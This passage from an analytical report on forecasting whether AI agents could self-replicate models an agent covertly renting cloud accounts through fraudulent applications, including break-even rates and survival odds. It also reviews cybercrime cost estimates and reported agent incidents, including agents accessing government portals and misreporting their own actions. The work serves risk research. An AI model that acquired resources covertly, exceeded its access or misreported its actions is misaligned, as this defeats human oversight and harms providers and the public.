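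Righetti concluded that the total was probably between $30 billion and $300 billion, and put little trust in estimates in the trillions. The largest estimate in the table may be too high, because a survey can already include unreported losses, and doubling its total would count those losses twice. The FBI's figure for reported losses has since risen, passing $20 billion in 2025 according to Risky Bulletin's *Cybercrime losses passed $20 billion last year*. The same multiplication would now give at least $160 billion.

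Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a paper for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They put the annual cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $100 billion of that is spending on prevention and $125 billion is what businesses spend on repairs and other responses, which leaves roughly $275 billion in criminal revenue.

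Even this total depends on assumptions. Firms in the British survey behind the business figure reported only the cost of their worst incident of the year, and Lukosiute and colleagues tripled that cost to allow for the rest. Without the tripling, businesses' losses would be about $60 billion instead of $200 billion. If each of the 20 or so incidents a year had been as costly as the worst, losses would be about $1.2 trillion. For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that the six crimes in an American survey make up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals. Their paper also gives a share of 14% for 2024, which would raise individuals' losses from about $200 billion to $440 billion.

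The total is too uncertain to show whether AI is increasing cybercrime. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, but the 90% interval is nine times as wide. Lukosiute and colleagues recommend tracking more specific signs instead, such as AI-generated code in malicious software.

Nor would an exact total give the chance that one attempt succeeds, because

total revenue = number of attempts × success rate × average gain per success

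If criminals took $275 billion at an average of $1,000 per successful fraud, they succeeded 275 million times. They could have done this with 550 million attempts at a success rate of 50%, or with 275 billion attempts at a success rate of 0.1%.

Revenue per criminal is also uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues tried to calculate the revenue of scam centres, many of whose workers are trafficking victims, from estimates of 370,000 to 500,000 workers. Based on the monthly quotas that escaped workers described, the centres would take in $111 billion to $300 billion a year, but nobody knows how often workers meet those quotas. Based on the prices for which centres sell or release workers, the total would be $0.7 billion to $35 billion a year.

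Average earnings would hide large differences between criminals. According to an essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, a few criminals do well, but cybercrime is "a relentless, low-profit struggle for ...". If that is right, a newcomer, whether human or AI, could have poor prospects even if total revenues are large.

### SaferAI's risk model

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a model that estimates attempts and success separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack by people who use AI. For each kind, the model multiplies four quantities:

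expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The baseline values describe a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Murray and colleagues took them from news reports, government agencies, police forces and security companies, often using data from the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of values, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

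The team had very little data on failed attempts. One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The team needed to know how many attacks a ten-person gang attempts in a year, but they found no direct count, so they made three rough estimates. They got about 150 from a gang's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the steady income a gang would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500, giving most weight to the estimate from working hours.

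Past cases suggested that each gang member carried out three or four successful attacks a year, and the team arrived at the figure of 350 attempts by assuming that 10% succeed. But multiplying the team's most likely values for the separate steps of an attack gives a success rate of about 6%. At that rate, the gang would need about 550 attempts for the same number of successes, which is above the top of the team's range.

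Murray and colleagues found a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. That is about 160,000 attempts for each of an assumed 3,000 attackers, with only a handful of successes each. They suspected that such counts include every fraudulent email or automated scan. The same attacker could therefore have a success rate of 10% or of about 1 in 40,000, depending on what counts as an attempt. A forecaster who applies a success rate from fraud data to an AI agent has to count the agent's attempts in the same way.

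Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change the ransomware baseline. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers and then made new estimates. The team fitted a probability distribution to each answer, then used a computer to repeatedly draw values from these distributions and multiply them, producing a range of outcomes. Each draw used only one expert's answers, so it never combined one expert's high number of attempts with another's low chance of success.

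For the other eight scenarios, an AI model supplied the estimates by playing five different experts. The team had tested this method on the ransomware example, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities.

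These ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty, but they don't correct for missing cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers mostly publicise their successes and that victims can report only the attacks they detect. Experts who learned from the same incomplete records may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not reveal the error. The team recommends against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

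### A forecast in steps

A forecaster can also treat attempts and success separately for an AI agent, and then estimate how long each account lasts instead of how much damage it does. The forecaster first has to define success in a way that someone could later check. For example, the question could be whether an agent that starts with one rented account will have at least one account open a year later, without human help.

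The next step is to choose past cases in which people wanted the same thing. The long-running human frauds are a better match than card thefts, but none has a known success rate, and no well-known covert test of cloud providers supplies one. The earlier invented records can still show how the calculation works. Their recorded success rate is 22%, with a corrected range from 3% to 49%. Even this range might be too narrow for a real forecast, since the GAO's fictitious applicants succeeded 90% of the time.

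The forecaster then needs a loss rate. This example uses 0.2 a month, which is also invented. It lies between the rates of about 0.006 in the GAO's tests and about 0.6 for Parks's cloud accounts, if he used them one after another.

Finally, the agent can replace the accounts it loses. Its replacement rate is the number of applications it makes per live account per month, multiplied by the share that succeed. It breaks even when the replacement rate equals the loss rate:

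break-even applications = loss rate ÷ success rate

At the low end of the range, the success rate before rounding is 3.1%, so the agent needs 0.2 ÷ 0.031, or about 6.5 applications per live account per month. At the high end, it needs 0.2 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.4, which is one application every two and a half months. With Parks's loss rate, it would need about 20 applications per month at the low end and 1.2 at the high end.

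If an application costs $25, the invented price used earlier, each account must bring in about $160 a month at the low end and $10 at the high end for the agent to break even. The agent's income therefore matters as much as its success rate. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive test measures both what agents earn and what they spend.

An agent that on average replaces accounts as fast as it loses them can still lose them all. The next table gives the chance, under the earlier replacement model, that an agent starting with one account has at least one a year later. The loss rate is 0.2 throughout.

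| Applications per live account per month | 3.1% succeed | 22% succeed | 49% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| 10 | 43% | 91% | 96% |

A forecaster who could not rule out any of these combinations would have to give a range of 9% to 96%. The bottom of the range would be lower for an agent that didn't yet have an account. With ten applications, such an agent would get at least one account 27% of the time at the low success rate and almost always at the high one.

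A range this wide is of little use as a prediction, but it helps show what to measure next. Learning that exactly 22% of applications succeed would still leave a range of 11% to 91%. Learning instead that the agent makes one application a month would shrink the range to 11% to 60%. Knowing the number of applications helps more here because it varies by a factor of 100 in the table, while the success rate varies by a factor of 16. Fraud records seldom count attempts, but researchers could measure how many applications an agent can make and afford without testing the agent on a real bank.

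The bottom row probably overstates the agent's chances. At ten applications a month and a 49% success rate, each account would produce almost five new ones every month. The agent would soon run short of identities or have many accounts closed at once, and this version of the model doesn't include either possibility.

### How an agent differs from a human fraudster

Correcting for missing cases improves the estimate of how often human fraudsters succeed, but an agent's chances could still be quite different.

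An agent can work at any hour and apply again within minutes of losing an account. This should raise its replacement rate, though perhaps not by much. There is good evidence, including the cases of Parks and the alleged distillers, that people can already replace accounts quickly. An agent would also have to wait if a provider took three days to check a document. There is almost no evidence on how much faster an agent would be than a person against real providers.

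The number of attempts could matter more. An agent that makes ten times as many applications gets ten times as many accounts if the success rate stays the same. But a large batch is easier to recognise, which would lower the success rate and raise the loss rate. In SaferAI's model, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed most when attackers used AI. The simulated experts' responses cited the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as limits on attackers. This is weak evidence, because the simulated experts tended to give lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did, and the model covers people who use AI rather than agents acting alone.

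An agent has no body and no legal identity, which lowers its success rate wherever a provider or bank insists on a real person. The evidence for this is fairly strong. All four of the long-running human frauds relied on people, and Qu and colleagues expect agents to face significant challenges with traditional banks for this reason. The size of the effect is less clear. Every model failed RepliBench's simulated identity check in spring 2025, but models have improved greatly since. The disadvantage also disappears if a provider hardly checks identity.

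Police can't arrest an agent, but this probably makes little difference to a one-year forecast, because arrests often come late, as Parks's did. It matters more that an agent has no reason to stop while it needs its computers, so its access should last longer than the average human fraud with the same risk of discovery. This reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured how many human frauds end because the fraudster chose to stop.

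A human helper could make up for much of what an agent lacks. Chapman's case is strong evidence that a helper can do this for human fraudsters. Whether people would do the same for an AI agent is unknown, although some might for money. A commenter on Segerie's essay predicted that replication would become feasible with human involvement before it did without. Relying on one helper is also a weakness, as it was in Chapman's scheme. An agent with a helper would not meet the definition of success used above, so a forecaster should estimate its chances separately.

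### The dark figure of AI incidents

Using records of what AI agents have already done wrong would avoid the comparison with humans. But these records also have a dark figure, because they include an incident only if somebody notices it and makes it public. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that the Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals.

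Wang and colleagues collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They compared each one with the most detailed source they could find, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because a number, a date or the name of a model was wrong. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Agents can also misreport their own actions, so asking them does not reliably reveal the missing cases.

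The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models in them. The agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in matching versions without the suspected cause. As in a covert test, the researchers knew the outcome of every run. But they built each situation from one in which an agent had reportedly already caused harm, so the 18% to 33% range is probably far higher than the rate at which current models cause harm in ordinary use.

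Most of these incidents also have little to do with replication. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent missed a hazard while doing its task. A company will usually notice if its database disappears, and may say so publicly. An agent that quietly rented a server and paid the bill would be much less likely to appear in a collection like this one.
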